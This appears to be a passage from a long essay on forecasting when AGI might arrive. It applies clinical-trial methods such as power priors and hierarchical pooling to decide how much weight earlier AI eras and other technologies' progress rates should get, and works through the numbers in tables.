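Counting the earlier AI booms at half weight is one use of a method that biostatisticians developed for clinical trials. A small new trial often follows a larger old one of a similar treatment. The old data are still useful, but medical practice changes, so an old patient should perhaps count for less than a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, turned this idea into a general prior. In a technology forecast, it can give past failures any weight from full to zero.

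### The power prior

The likelihood of the old data is the probability that each possible value of the unknown parameter gave to them. Ibrahim and Chen raise it to a power a0, the discount weight, which lies between 0 and 1:

prior for the new data ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^a0 × initial prior.

If a0 = 1, this is an ordinary Bayesian update on the old data. If a0 = 0, the old data have no effect.

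In the running example, a yearly chance of success p gives the slow era's 55 failures a probability of (1 − p)^55. Raising this to the power a0 gives (1 − p)^(55·a0), which is the likelihood of 55·a0 failures. *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* reads the weight in the same way for patients, with n0 old patients counting as a0 × n0 new ones. The forecaster therefore counts 55·a0 + 15 failures in all, and with α = 1 the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is

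10/(γ + 55·a0 + 24).

| Discount weight a0 | Failures counted | Laplace, γ = 2 | γ = 100 | γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 12.3% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 42.5 | 18.7% | 6.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 27.0% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 15 | 38.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

With γ = 100, changing the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 moves the forecast by less than a percentage point. With γ = 300, the weight hardly matters, for the same reason that the start time hardly mattered.

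### Forgetting a little each year

A single discount weight still needs a boundary between old and new. Exponential forgetting does without one by reducing the weight of every past failure by the same proportion each year. With a yearly factor of 0.95, the failure in 2026 counts fully, the one in 2025 counts as 0.95 of a failure, the one in 2012 as 0.49 and the one in 1957 as 0.03. The total is

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^69 = (1 − 0.95^70)/0.05 = 19.4,

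and with γ = 100 the forecast is 7.8%. About 8.7 of these effective failures come from the slow era and 10.7 from the fast one. A factor of 0.99 leaves about 50 failures and a forecast of 6.3%. A factor of 0.9 leaves ten and gives 8.4%, which is higher than restarting the count in 2012 because it discounts the fast era's failures too.

Over long periods, forgetting has the drawback of limiting how far the estimated hazard can fall. With a factor of 0.95, the effective number of failures can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20, so with γ = 100 the hazard can never fall below 1/120. After a thousand years without AGI, the forecaster would still give the next year a 0.8% chance. Like restarting the count, forgetting gives the same forecast whether progress sped up or slowed down in 2012.

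### Davidson's weights for ancient years

Davidson used a form of discounting for the start-time of 5000 BC, which had given a forecast of only about 0.2% with every year at full weight. Davidson tried three ways of weighting the years:

- by world population, on the view that twice as many people should make twice as much progress;
- by the percentage growth of the world economy in that year;
- by the percentage growth of French GDP per person, as a measure of technological progress in leading countries.

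The last is the most relevant in principle, but the ancient data for it are the least certain. Davidson scaled each set of weights so that the years from 1956 to 2020 averaged one trial each. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 trials, an average of 2% to 3% of a trial per year.

| Weighting of years before 1956 | Trials before 1956 | Laplace, γ = 2 | γ = 100 | γ = 300 | γ = 1000 |
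|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 168 | 6.4% | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Economic growth | 220 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 7.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 1.3% |
| Ignored | 0 | 20% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |

Even at a weight of 2% to 3% each, the years from 5000 BC to 1956 add up to more failures than the whole history of AI research. They roughly halve the forecast at γ = 100 and bring even the forecast from Laplace's rule down to about 5% to 7%. Davidson treated this as a reason for anyone who takes very early start-times seriously to avoid the top of the 1% to 9% range. The same adjustment can be made by lowering the first-trial probability instead. Starting in 5000 BC with γ = 100 and 139 weighted trials before 1956 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with γ = 239.

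Davidson justifies the low weights by arguing that the yearly chance of success was lower in ancient times, which is different from saying that ancient failures are poor evidence. For past failures, the two have the same effect on the likelihood, because a year with 3% of a modern year's chance of success and a year whose failure counts at 3% both contribute (1 − p)^0.03.

The trial model and discounting can give very different forecasts. In the running example, a fast year contains 3.3 trials and a slow year about 30% as many. With γ = 100, the trial model gave a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, whereas a discount weight of 0.3 on the slow era gives only 7.1%. The trial model gives the higher figure because it takes 1/100 as the initial chance of success in a slow year, which makes the initial chance in a fast year more than three times as high. Discounting takes 1/100 as the initial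 chance in a fast year too and, like a later start-time, cannot raise the present hazard above it.

### Estimating the weight from the data

Critics of the power prior mainly object that a0 is hard to choose. Ibrahim and Chen recommend repeating the analysis with both small and large values of a0 rather than relying on one. They also propose treating a0 as unknown, giving it a beta prior and updating it with the data.

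Their example used a trial of the AIDS drug AZT with 823 patients as old data for a later trial with 183. When the prior for the weight on the old data had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the posterior mean was 0.02, so the larger trial had almost no effect on the result. Only a prior with a mean of 0.99 kept much of the old data, with a posterior mean of 0.53, and only that prior gave a 95% interval for the drug's effect that excluded zero.

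This collapse was mostly a fault in the formula. The probability of the exact outcomes of 823 patients is tiny, and a larger weight raises it to a higher power, which makes it smaller still. The formula therefore penalises large weights regardless of the new trial's results. *A note on the power prior* (Branson, Spiegelhalter and Neuenschwander, 2009) showed that this way of estimating the weight is inappropriate and recommended a modified version.

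Ye, Han and colleagues explain a related problem in *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis*. Suppose the old data are three successes in ten trials. An analyst can use the probability of the exact sequence observed or the probability of three successes in any order, which is 120 times as large. The factor of 120 normally cancels because it does not depend on p, the probability of success. But if the analyst weights the old data by raising the likelihood to an unknown power a0, the factor becomes 120^a0, which favors a0 = 1 over a0 = 0 by 120 to 1. Two analysts with the same data and beliefs could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they wrote the likelihood differently.

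The normalised power prior fixes both problems. For each value of a0, it divides the discounted likelihood by its average over the initial prior. Constant factors in the likelihood then cancel, and the old data cannot change the weight until there are new data to compare them with.

### What an unbroken record implies about the weight

In the running example, the normalised version judges each a0 by how well the discounted slow era would have predicted the fast one. With γ = 100 and α = 1, the chance of 15 more failures after 55·a0 counted ones is

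(99 + 55·a0)/(114 + 55·a0).

This probability is 0.911 for a0 = 1 and 0.868 for a0 = 0. Neither era produced AGI, so their arrival records agree and mildly favor giving the old era full weight. The same two probabilities appeared in the comparison between one hazard and separate hazards, because a0 = 1 keeps a single hazard and a0 = 0 starts again with a separate one for the fast era. Weights between 0 and 1 also predict the fast era less well than full weight does.

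The fast-era data are too weak to determine the weight. If every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the data move the mean only from 0.500 to 0.504. Averaging over the posterior gives a 6.7% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, almost the same as fixing the weight at 0.5. Isaac Gravestock and Leonhard Held proposed another method for clinical trials, which sets the weight, a0, to the single value that best predicts the new data. Here that value is 1, which returns the forecast to 5.6%, although the evidence favors full weight over no weight by only 1.05 to 1.

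Adding patients to each trial would not help much in estimating how much weight to give the older one. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, examined two trials that compared the same two drugs for a bowel infection. The trials gave almost identical risk ratios, 1.16 and 1.17, yet the posterior for the weight stayed close to its uniform prior. They showed that even if two data sets match perfectly and contain unlimited numbers of patients, the mean weight rises at best from 0.5 to 0.6. With only two trials, it is very hard to learn how much trials differ, however many patients each one has.

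Disagreement between the old and new data affects the estimated weight much more than agreement does. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* that any fixed difference between the two data sets, however small, drives the weight to zero as both grow. For AGI, there can be no conflict until the technology arrives, so the prior on a0 almost entirely determines the weight. A forecaster might as well choose the weight by judgement and explain the choice.

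### Other ways to borrow from an old era

Bennett, White and colleagues (2021), in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*, compared several alternatives for trials with yes-or-no outcomes. They proposed setting the weight to the probability that the old and new rates are within a chosen margin of each other. With γ = 100, the two eras' hazards have about a 70% chance of being within one percentage point of each other, which gives a forecast of 6.1%, and about a 50% chance of being within half a point, which gives 6.6%. The forecaster now has to choose a margin instead of a weight, though the margin may be easier to discuss.

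A commensurate prior gives the new era its own rate but centres that rate on the old one. In the version Bennett and colleagues tested, the log-odds of success in the new trial equal those in the old trial plus a random change, and another parameter sets the typical size of that change. For two eras this is a random walk with one step, much like the example with a tripled or reduced hazard, which gave 7.0%. Bennett and colleagues note that it is hard to predict how strongly the prior on the size parameter will affect the amount of borrowing from the old trial.

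A robust mixture prior gives probability 1 − m to the hypothesis that the old data apply in full, and probability m to the hypothesis that the new situation is different, in which case the analysis starts from a vague prior. *Robust meta-analytic-predictive priors in clinical trials with historical control information* (2014) recommends the vague component because it makes the analysis react faster when old and new data conflict.

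For the running example, let m be 50%. If the vague component is the original prior with γ = 100, the fast era's failures reduce that component's probability to 48.8%, and the forecast is 0.512 × 5.6% + 0.488 × 8.1%, or 6.8%. Bennett and colleagues use a flat prior, which for AGI is Laplace's rule. The 15 failures reduce the flat component's probability to 6.4%, but it gives a 38.5% chance of AGI within ten years. The total forecast is 7.7%, and the flat component still contributes almost a third of it. A vague component that is harmless in a drug trial, where successes and failures quickly correct it, can distort the forecast for a technology that has not yet arrived.

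Drug regulators face the same choices. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, the US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 draft guidance asks companies to find all relevant outside data, including unfavorable studies, specify the prior in advance, and state how many patients' worth of information it contributes. An AGI forecaster could similarly fix the discount before calculating the forecast and report the effective number of failures.

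### Using old measurements of the pace of progress

A progress indicator is measured in each era, so forecasters can use the data to estimate how much the eras differ. They then have to decide how much weight to give an old average when estimating the present pace. Including older data reduces random error but pulls the estimate towards a pace that may no longer apply.

Suppose the new era's measured mean has variance v1 and the old era's has variance v0, with independent errors, and the true pace shifted by δ between them. Give the old mean a weight of q and the new mean 1 − q. The old mean then biases the estimate by qδ, and the expected squared error is

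q²δ² + q²v0 + (1 − q)²v1.

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the weight that minimises this error:

q = v1/(v1 + v0 + δ²).

The old mean should get more weight when the new one is noisy and less when the shift is large. At the best weight q on the old mean, the squared error is v1(1 − q), where v1 is the squared error from using the new data alone. If the best weight is 30%, including the old mean reduces the squared error by 30%.

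Suppose a capability index's yearly gains scatter around each era's true average with a standard deviation of 0.2 units. With 16 old years and 4 new ones, v0 is 0.0025 and v1 is 0.01. The larger shift below, 0.34 units a year, is about equal to the jump that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores in 2024.

| Shift in yearly pace | Best weight on old mean | Typical error, new years only | Typical error, all years equally | Typical error, best weight |
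|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.058 |
| 0.34 | 8% | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.096 |

Discarding the old years nearly doubles the typical error after a small shift. After a large shift, the old years are almost useless, and weighting all twenty years equally nearly triples the typical error.

We can also express the best weight as a power prior with a0 = v0/(v0 + δ²), which is 0.5 for the small shift and 0.02 for the large one. The sixteen old years are then worth eight new years in the first case and about four months in the second. Collecting more old data would barely help after the large shift, because even an unlimited amount would be worth at most (0.2/0.34)² ≈ 0.35 new years.

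The difference also affects an arrival forecast. The running example used the faster pace that Ho and colleagues fitted after the break, and it gave a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Pooling the old and new paces as if all twenty years were alike would lower that chance to 16%. Giving the old pace an 8% weight leaves the chance at 23%.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate δ from the same noisy data. If there was no shift, the best weight on the old mean in this example is 80%. But random error alone makes the squared difference between the two measured means average 0.0125, and a forecaster who mistook that for a real shift would give the old mean a weight of only 40%.

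Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, studied the same trade-off for regression forecasts. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the best forecast often uses some data from before a break. Older data help more when the break is small, when few observations have followed it, and when the series became noisier afterwards. But in their simulations, estimating the break and then calculating how much old data to keep usually worked slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break, because errors in the break's estimated date and size outweighed the gain.

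They also tried averaging forecasts from many different starting dates, which requires no estimate of the break at all. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean squared forecast error, compared with using all the data, when one coefficient changed 25 observations before the end of a series of 100:

| Method | Small break | Large break |
|---|---|---|
| Only data after the true break date | 25% | 63% |
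| Only data after the estimated break date | 14% | 60% |
| Calculated share of old data, estimated break | 12% | 57% |
| Average over many starting dates | 21% | 44% |

When the break was large, its date was easy to find, and dropping the old data worked best. When the break was small, averaging over several starting dates worked better than trying to locate the break. With no break, averaging raised the error by only 3%. A forecaster who has an AI index with a few dozen points and suspects a recent acceleration, but is unsure when it began, can therefore fit the trend from several starting dates and average the results.

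## Pooling rates of progress across technologies

Two eras were too few to estimate from data how much weight to give the old one, so the forecaster had to choose it by judgement. Fifty groups make that estimate much easier. Researchers have measured how fast costs fell for transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of industrial chemicals. A hierarchical model uses the differences between these rates to estimate how much weight a forecast for one technology should give to the others.

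### The model and its weight

Suppose each technology has a true rate of progress r, and the true rates of all technologies follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. Nobody observes r itself. A researcher measures a rate y, which differs from r by a random error with standard deviation σ, the standard error. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density of r is proportional to

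exp(−(y − r)²/2σ²) × exp(−(r − μ)²/2τ²).

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (y − r)/σ² = (r − μ)/τ², and solving for r gives

estimated rate = w × y + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The weight w on the technology's own data rises when the measurement is more precise or when technologies differ more from one another. The standard deviation of the estimate is σ√w, which is smaller than σ.

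If τ is zero, every technology has the same rate and w is zero, which statisticians call complete pooling. As τ grows, w approaches 1 and the estimate for each technology depends almost entirely on its own data. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a review of statistical methods, describes partial pooling as a middle ground between these extremes that stabilizes estimates for groups with few observations. For a technology with no data, the best guess is μ, with a standard deviation of τ.

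The forecaster can estimate μ and τ from the same data. Measurement error makes the measured rates vary more than the true ones, so subtracting the average σ² from the variance of the measured rates gives an estimate of τ². A fully Bayesian analysis also puts priors on μ and τ. These priors hardly matter with fifty groups but can dominate the result with three.

### Transistors and DNA sequencing

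*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives rates of progress for 53 technologies whose costs clearly fell. Each rate is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of cost, so a rate of 0.11 means that costs fall by about 10% a year. The 53 rates have a mean of about 0.11 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Measurement error accounts for less than a tenth of their variance, so τ, the standard deviation of the true rates, is also about 0.15.

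The cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year over 38 years of data, and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.24. With 37 changes, the standard error of the rate is 0.24/√37, or 0.039. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster, by 0.84 a year, but the data cover only 13 years and the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.83, so the standard error of the rate is 0.83/√12, or 0.240.

| Technology | Measured rate | Standard error σ | Weight on own data | Pooled estimate |
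|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.039 | 93.5% | 0.47 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.240 | 28.2% | 0.32 |

Pooling barely changes the estimated rate of progress for transistors, but it cuts the estimate for DNA sequencing by more than half, so sequencing goes from the faster of the two to the slower. It also reduces the standard deviation of the sequencing estimate from 0.24 to 0.13.

I would not trust the 0.32, though.

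The 53 rates do not look like draws from one bell curve. Forty-eight lie between 0.01 and 0.12, while the other five (four kinds of computer hardware and DNA sequencing) lie between 0.36 and 0.84. Pooling sequencing with only the four hardware series, which average 0.47, gives an estimate of about 0.5 for its rate. The volatility of sequencing costs also suggests that sequencing belongs with the hardware. Farmer and Lafond found that the standard deviation of yearly cost changes is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times a technology's rate of progress, so a slow technology would rarely be as erratic as sequencing was.

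### Pooling forecast errors

The largest tests on historical data fit each technology's trend to its own data instead of shrinking the rates in this way. They pool the forecast errors across technologies to estimate what those errors have in common.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected 10 to 39 years of data on each of 62 technologies and compared six formulas for predicting cost. The best known are a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They tested each formula with hindcasts from every possible past date.

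They then modelled how the errors grew. The square root of the error, measured in logarithms, rose roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon. Each technology had its own intercept and slope, drawn from a common distribution. This is a hierarchical model of forecast errors rather than rates of progress. It described the differences between technologies with three parameters, whereas separate intercepts and slopes would have needed 124.

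Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. One formula fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it. Among the other five, forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Farmer and Lafond used a simpler forecasting model, a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by the technology's average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m yearly changes and looks h years ahead, the expected squared error is

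K² × (h + h²/m),

where K is the technology's volatility, the standard deviation of its yearly changes. The h comes from future shocks. The h²/m comes from error in the estimated rate, which takes the forecast further off course every year. When the forecaster also has to estimate K, the expected squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

Dividing each error by its predicted size should make the errors for all technologies and horizons follow a single distribution. To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts, each using six years of data to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent yearly shocks would produce. Letting part of each shock carry over into the following year removed the discrepancy.

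The series were too short to estimate this carry-over separately for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. A value of 0.63 matched the forecast errors, but the individual estimates averaged about 0.25, which suggests that the model is incomplete. They still estimated the rate and volatility separately for each technology. Their forecast for solar panels therefore used other technologies only to set the carry-over and to check that the error bars were about the right width. It gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

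Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 technologies. They again pooled the shape of the error distribution and a single carry-over value, here 0.19, but gave each technology its own volatility and response to production. With each doubling of cumulative production, costs fell by about 23% for solar panels but only about 5% for wind turbines.

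Forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly more accurate than those from a trend in time, even though they used the true future production figures. Production usually grows at a fairly steady percentage rate, and cumulative production, which Wright's law uses to measure experience, grows even more steadily, so experience and time rise together. This makes it hard to tell from such data whether doubling production would speed up progress or whether costs would have fallen anyway. The same difficulty applies to AI as long as training compute grows steadily.

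### Predicting a rate from patents

A hierarchical model can replace μ with a prediction based on a measured trait of each technology. The estimated rate for a technology with little data then moves towards the rates of technologies with a similar trait, instead of towards one average for all technologies, and τ describes the differences in rate that the trait does not explain.

Patent citations may help predict how fast a technology improves. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared 28 areas of technology and found that performance improved faster where new patents quickly attracted citations, with a correlation of 0.76.

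*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) extended the idea to 1,757 areas covering 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and 2015. The study predicted improvement rates from patent centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents. It fitted the relation between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate on 30 technologies with measured performance, then used it to predict the rate elsewhere. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) provides the underlying measurements.

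The predicted rates average 19% a year, but more than 60% of the areas improve by less than 12.5%. The rates range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and similar skin treatments to 229% for managing computer networks, and the 20 fastest areas all involve software. The number of patents in an area, a rough measure of research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation.

These rates are predictions, and the true rates probably vary more than the predicted ones. An earlier version of the centrality measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate, which would account for about 64% of the variance. Singh and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in software, so the highest predicted rates extend a relation fitted mostly to other kinds of technology. This is a serious weakness in a prior for AI.

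### What an AI forecast can borrow

A new AI series may have only three or four yearly points, too few to estimate its volatility, but the link between speed and volatility across other technologies gives a starting value. If the natural log of the cost of some AI task has been falling by 0.50 a year, the estimated volatility is about 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.50, or 0.40. With five yearly changes to estimate the rate, the typical error three years ahead is 0.40 × √(3 + 9/5), or 0.88. The central forecast is a fall to 22% of the present cost, with a one-standard-deviation range of 9% to 54%. If shocks carry over from year to year as much as Farmer and Lafond found, the typical error would be about a quarter larger.

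A forecast range that includes only uncertainty about the trend is too narrow. Ho and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for their capability index, which implies a gain of 1.35 to 2.0 units over three years. If the index follows a random walk and the trend is estimated from five yearly changes, then by the same formula future shocks contribute about 63% of the squared error. Including them widens the three-year range to about 1.1 to 2.2 units.

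A forecaster who expects a surge in compute to speed up AI progress should widen the forecast further, because inputs growing faster than before also make the amount of progress less certain. When past growth in cumulative production was steady, Lafond and colleagues' version of the formula multiplies the h²/m term by the square of the ratio of future to past growth. For a ten-year forecast from five yearly changes, doubling the growth rate raises the total from 30 to 90, so the typical error becomes 1.7 times as large.

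Other technologies also offer some evidence about how often rates of progress shift. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors kept falling as they lengthened the estimation window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as they would if each technology's rate were constant. If rates shifted often, old data would be misleading, and long windows would give worse forecasts than short ones. Their data contain several clear breaks, but these were not large or common enough to spoil the forecasts.

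That is a reason for some caution about the acceleration in AI benchmark scores. The earlier calculation started from a 50% chance that the acceleration was real and raised it to 72%. If a forecaster starts from 20% because of the record of other technologies, the same evidence raises it only to 40%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 in the running example falls from 21% to 18%. The 20% is illustrative, since the hindcasts do not measure how often a rate doubles.

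### Is AI one more draw?

All this borrowing assumes that technologies are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names before seeing any data would leave the forecaster's beliefs unchanged. Nagy and colleagues make this assumption by treating each technology as "drawn from an ensemble". They argue that information technologies improve faster than others but follow the same kind of curve. Farmer and Lafond call their own version of the assumption bold, but think the hindcasts support it. When they discarded half the technologies at random, the errors grew with the horizon in much the same way.

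These results are stronger evidence that technologies share a pattern of errors than that their rates of progress share a distribution. A forecaster also knows too much about AI to treat its rate as a random draw from a list that is mostly chemicals. Comparing AI with only computer hardware or software helps, but leaves few well-measured cases.

It is also unclear where AI would fall in the distribution, because its rate of progress depends heavily on the measure. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a rise of 0.55 units a year on their index corresponds to a rise of about 2.0 a year in the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The cost of matching one ARC-AGI-1 result fell roughly 400-fold in one year, a fall of 6.0 in the logarithm. The fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies had a rate of 0.84. Of the AI figures, only the ARC-AGI-1 figure measures cost, as Farmer and Lafond's do, and it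 comes from a single test on which progress was unusually fast.

The databases are selective too. They contain only technologies whose progress somebody recorded, and Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster who used the remaining 53 as a prior would assume that progress continues, which may itself be in doubt.

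The most important difference between AI and other technologies may be that AI can help with its own development. Better AI systems can write code and run experiments for AI research, whereas cheaper polyethylene does little to speed up research on polyethylene. Roughly constant rates of progress in other industries are therefore weak evidence against AI progress accelerating for this reason. Even without this effect, a constant rate may be a good approximation only over short periods, since Nagy and colleagues point to evidence that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long ones.

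A forecaster can address some of these objections without abandoning the model, by including known differences as traits, as the patent studies do, and using a larger τ to allow for unknown ones. But a larger τ also gives AI's own data more weight, so the less AI resembles other technologies, the less pooling helps.

### Pooling within AI

AI benchmarks, models and developers are numerous enough to form groups of their own. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint hierarchical model to the scores of AI agents on nine benchmarks. It separates the effects of the underlying model, the benchmark, the individual task and the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps). It also estimates interactions between these effects, such as a model doing unusually well with one scaffold.

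The model compares scores and does not estimate rates of progress, but both kinds of comparison depend on overlapping results. The model can compare benchmarks because some of the same models and scaffolds appear on several of them. If two sets of results have nothing in common, a hierarchical prior will still produce an estimate of the difference between them, but we cannot check it against the data. Chess programs from the 1990s and language models from the 2020s have almost no tests in common, so an estimate of how much faster progress was in the later era would depend heavily on the prior.

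Ho and colleagues also combine many benchmarks, but they use least squares with a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty acts like a normal prior whose spread they chose in advance, whereas a hierarchical model would estimate the spread from the data. They fit the capability of each AI system without assuming any trend, then calculate the rate of progress. One could extend the approach by giving each type of task its own rate, drawn from a common distribution. With many types of task, one could estimate from the data how much the rates vary, and the estimated rate for a type with few results would also draw on results from the other types.

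### From rates to arrivals

Every cost series begins after somebody has made the product, so the solar series shows how fast panels became cheaper but not how long it took to invent the first one. To turn a rate of progress into an arrival date, a forecaster must also know how much progress is still needed.

Suppose AGI lies 3 units above today's best systems on Ho and colleagues' index. Progress at 0.55 units a year would reach it in 5.5 years, and their 95% range for the rate gives 4.5 to 6.7 years. If the distance could be anything from 1 to 10 units, the range is 2 to 18 years even if the rate is known exactly. Pooling rates reduces only the uncertainty about the rate, which is the smaller of the two here.

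To pool arrivals directly, a forecaster needs a list of attempts to build new technologies, with the duration and outcome of each. Davidson's reference classes for the first-trial probability are an informal version of this. Davidson judged how relevant each class was to AGI and combined the results without a formula. He added that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested further classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold.

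In a hierarchical version, each project in a class has its own hazard, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape α and b virtual years. This is the same prior used earlier for piecewise hazards, but the forecaster now estimates α and b from the projects. The standard deviation of the hazards divided by their mean is 1/√α, so a larger α means the projects are more alike. Davidson makes the same connection informally, suggesting more virtual successes (a larger α) for a class of similar projects than for a mixed one. In Davidson's preferred range for α, 0.5 to 1, the standard deviation is 1 to 1.4 times the mean.

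A project that succeeded after t years contributes α × b^α/(b + t)^(α+1) to the likelihood. One that was abandoned or still unfinished after T years contributes (b/(b + T))^α. Leaving out the abandoned and unfinished projects therefore makes the estimated rate of success too high.

Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies, all of them successes, shows how much this matters. For simplicity, suppose that every success took exactly the median time of 75 years, that each missing failure also lasted 75 years, and that α = 1. The likelihood is then highest at

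b = 75 × (1 + failures/successes),

and the first-trial probability is 1/(b + 1). Applying it to the running example, with all 70 years of failure counted, gives:

| Failures per success | First-trial probability | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/76 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 1/151 | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1/301 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 1/826 | 1.1% |

Davidson's conservative estimate of 1/300 is about what the model gives with three failures for every success. The optimistic estimate of 1/50 is higher than the model gives even with no failures. A list of abandoned and unfinished projects could narrow this range, but someone would have to decide which were serious attempts by a scientific field and when each began.

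Combining several classes is harder. A standard hierarchical model puts each case in a single group, but AGI is both an ambitious scientific goal and a potentially transformative technology, so it belongs to more than one class. Davidson also used only four classes, which is too few to show reliably how much classes differ from one another, even though each class may contain dozens of projects.

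## Why two or three eras cannot show how much eras differ

Davidson's four reference classes were too few to show how much classes differ, and AI research has had even fewer eras. The hierarchical model is the same as before, with eras in place of technologies, so μ is now the average rate across eras and τ is how much the rate varies between them. A forecaster who wants recent progress to outweigh older progress needs a large τ.

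It helps to measure rates in natural logarithms, so that τ describes ratios between eras. Suppose that eras average one doubling of training compute a year, that a researcher measures two doublings a year in the latest era, and that the logarithm of this measurement has a standard error of 0.3. The weight formula from the previous section then gives:

| Between-era spread τ | Typical ratio between two eras' rates | Weight on the latest era's own data | Estimated doublings a year |
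|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10% | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 50% | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 92% | 1.89 |

The forecaster should mostly dismiss the speed-up if τ is 0.1 and mostly believe it if τ is 1. Two eras are too few to estimate τ from the data, although fifty technologies were enough.

### What one difference can show

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) fitted trends to the training compute of more than a hundred milestone AI systems. Compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and, excluding a small group of unusually large models, every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) still puts the doubling time since 2010 at about six months. The 2010 boundary is only an illustration here, and moving it to 2012 barely changed Sevilla and colleagues' results.

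Their ranges are 17.0 to 29.3 months for the slow era and 4.3 to 9.0 months for the fast one. If these are 95% intervals, the log rates have standard errors s₁ = 0.14 and s₂ = 0.19. The log rates differ by d = 1.32, so the fast rate is about 3.7 times the slow one.

The difference between two eras' measured rates has variance V = 2τ² + s₁² + s₂², because each true rate varies by τ² and each measurement adds its own error. With a flat prior on μ, all the information about τ comes from d, and the likelihood of τ is proportional to

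V^(−1/2) × exp(−d²/2V).

This is highest when V = d², which gives the estimate

τ² = (d² − s₁² − s₂²)/2,

or τ = 0.92. But the peak is very broad. The likelihood is at least half its maximum for every τ from 0.46 to 2.9. At the bottom of that range two eras typically differ by a factor of 1.5, and at the top by a factor of 16. At τ = 5, where the typical factor is more than 100, the likelihood is still 30% of its maximum.

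Knowing both doubling times exactly would narrow the range only slightly, to between 0.49 and 2.9, because the forecaster would still have only one difference to judge from when estimating how large such differences usually are.

The compute data do rule out a spread (τ) near zero, where the likelihood is about a millionth of its maximum. Two eras that clearly differ can set a lower bound on τ, but not a useful upper bound.

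With only two eras, the estimate of τ can be zero by chance even when the eras differ. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, simulated pairs of clinical trials and applied the same formula, setting τ to zero whenever the result for τ² was negative. With standard errors of 0.2, about the same as for the compute trends, the estimate was zero 29% of the time when the true τ was 0.5, and 15% when it was 1. A forecaster who accepted an estimate of zero would pool the two eras completely.

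### Why a flat prior fails

A prior that expresses no opinion about τ might give every value from zero upwards the same weight. With two eras, the resulting posterior cannot be made to integrate to one, because the likelihood falls only as 1/τ for large τ and the area under 1/τ is infinite. Cutting the prior off at some large value gives a valid posterior, but the estimate of τ then depends on the cut-off. For the compute data, the posterior median of τ is 2.9 with a cut-off of 10, 9.2 with a cut-off of 100 and 29 with a cut-off of 1,000.

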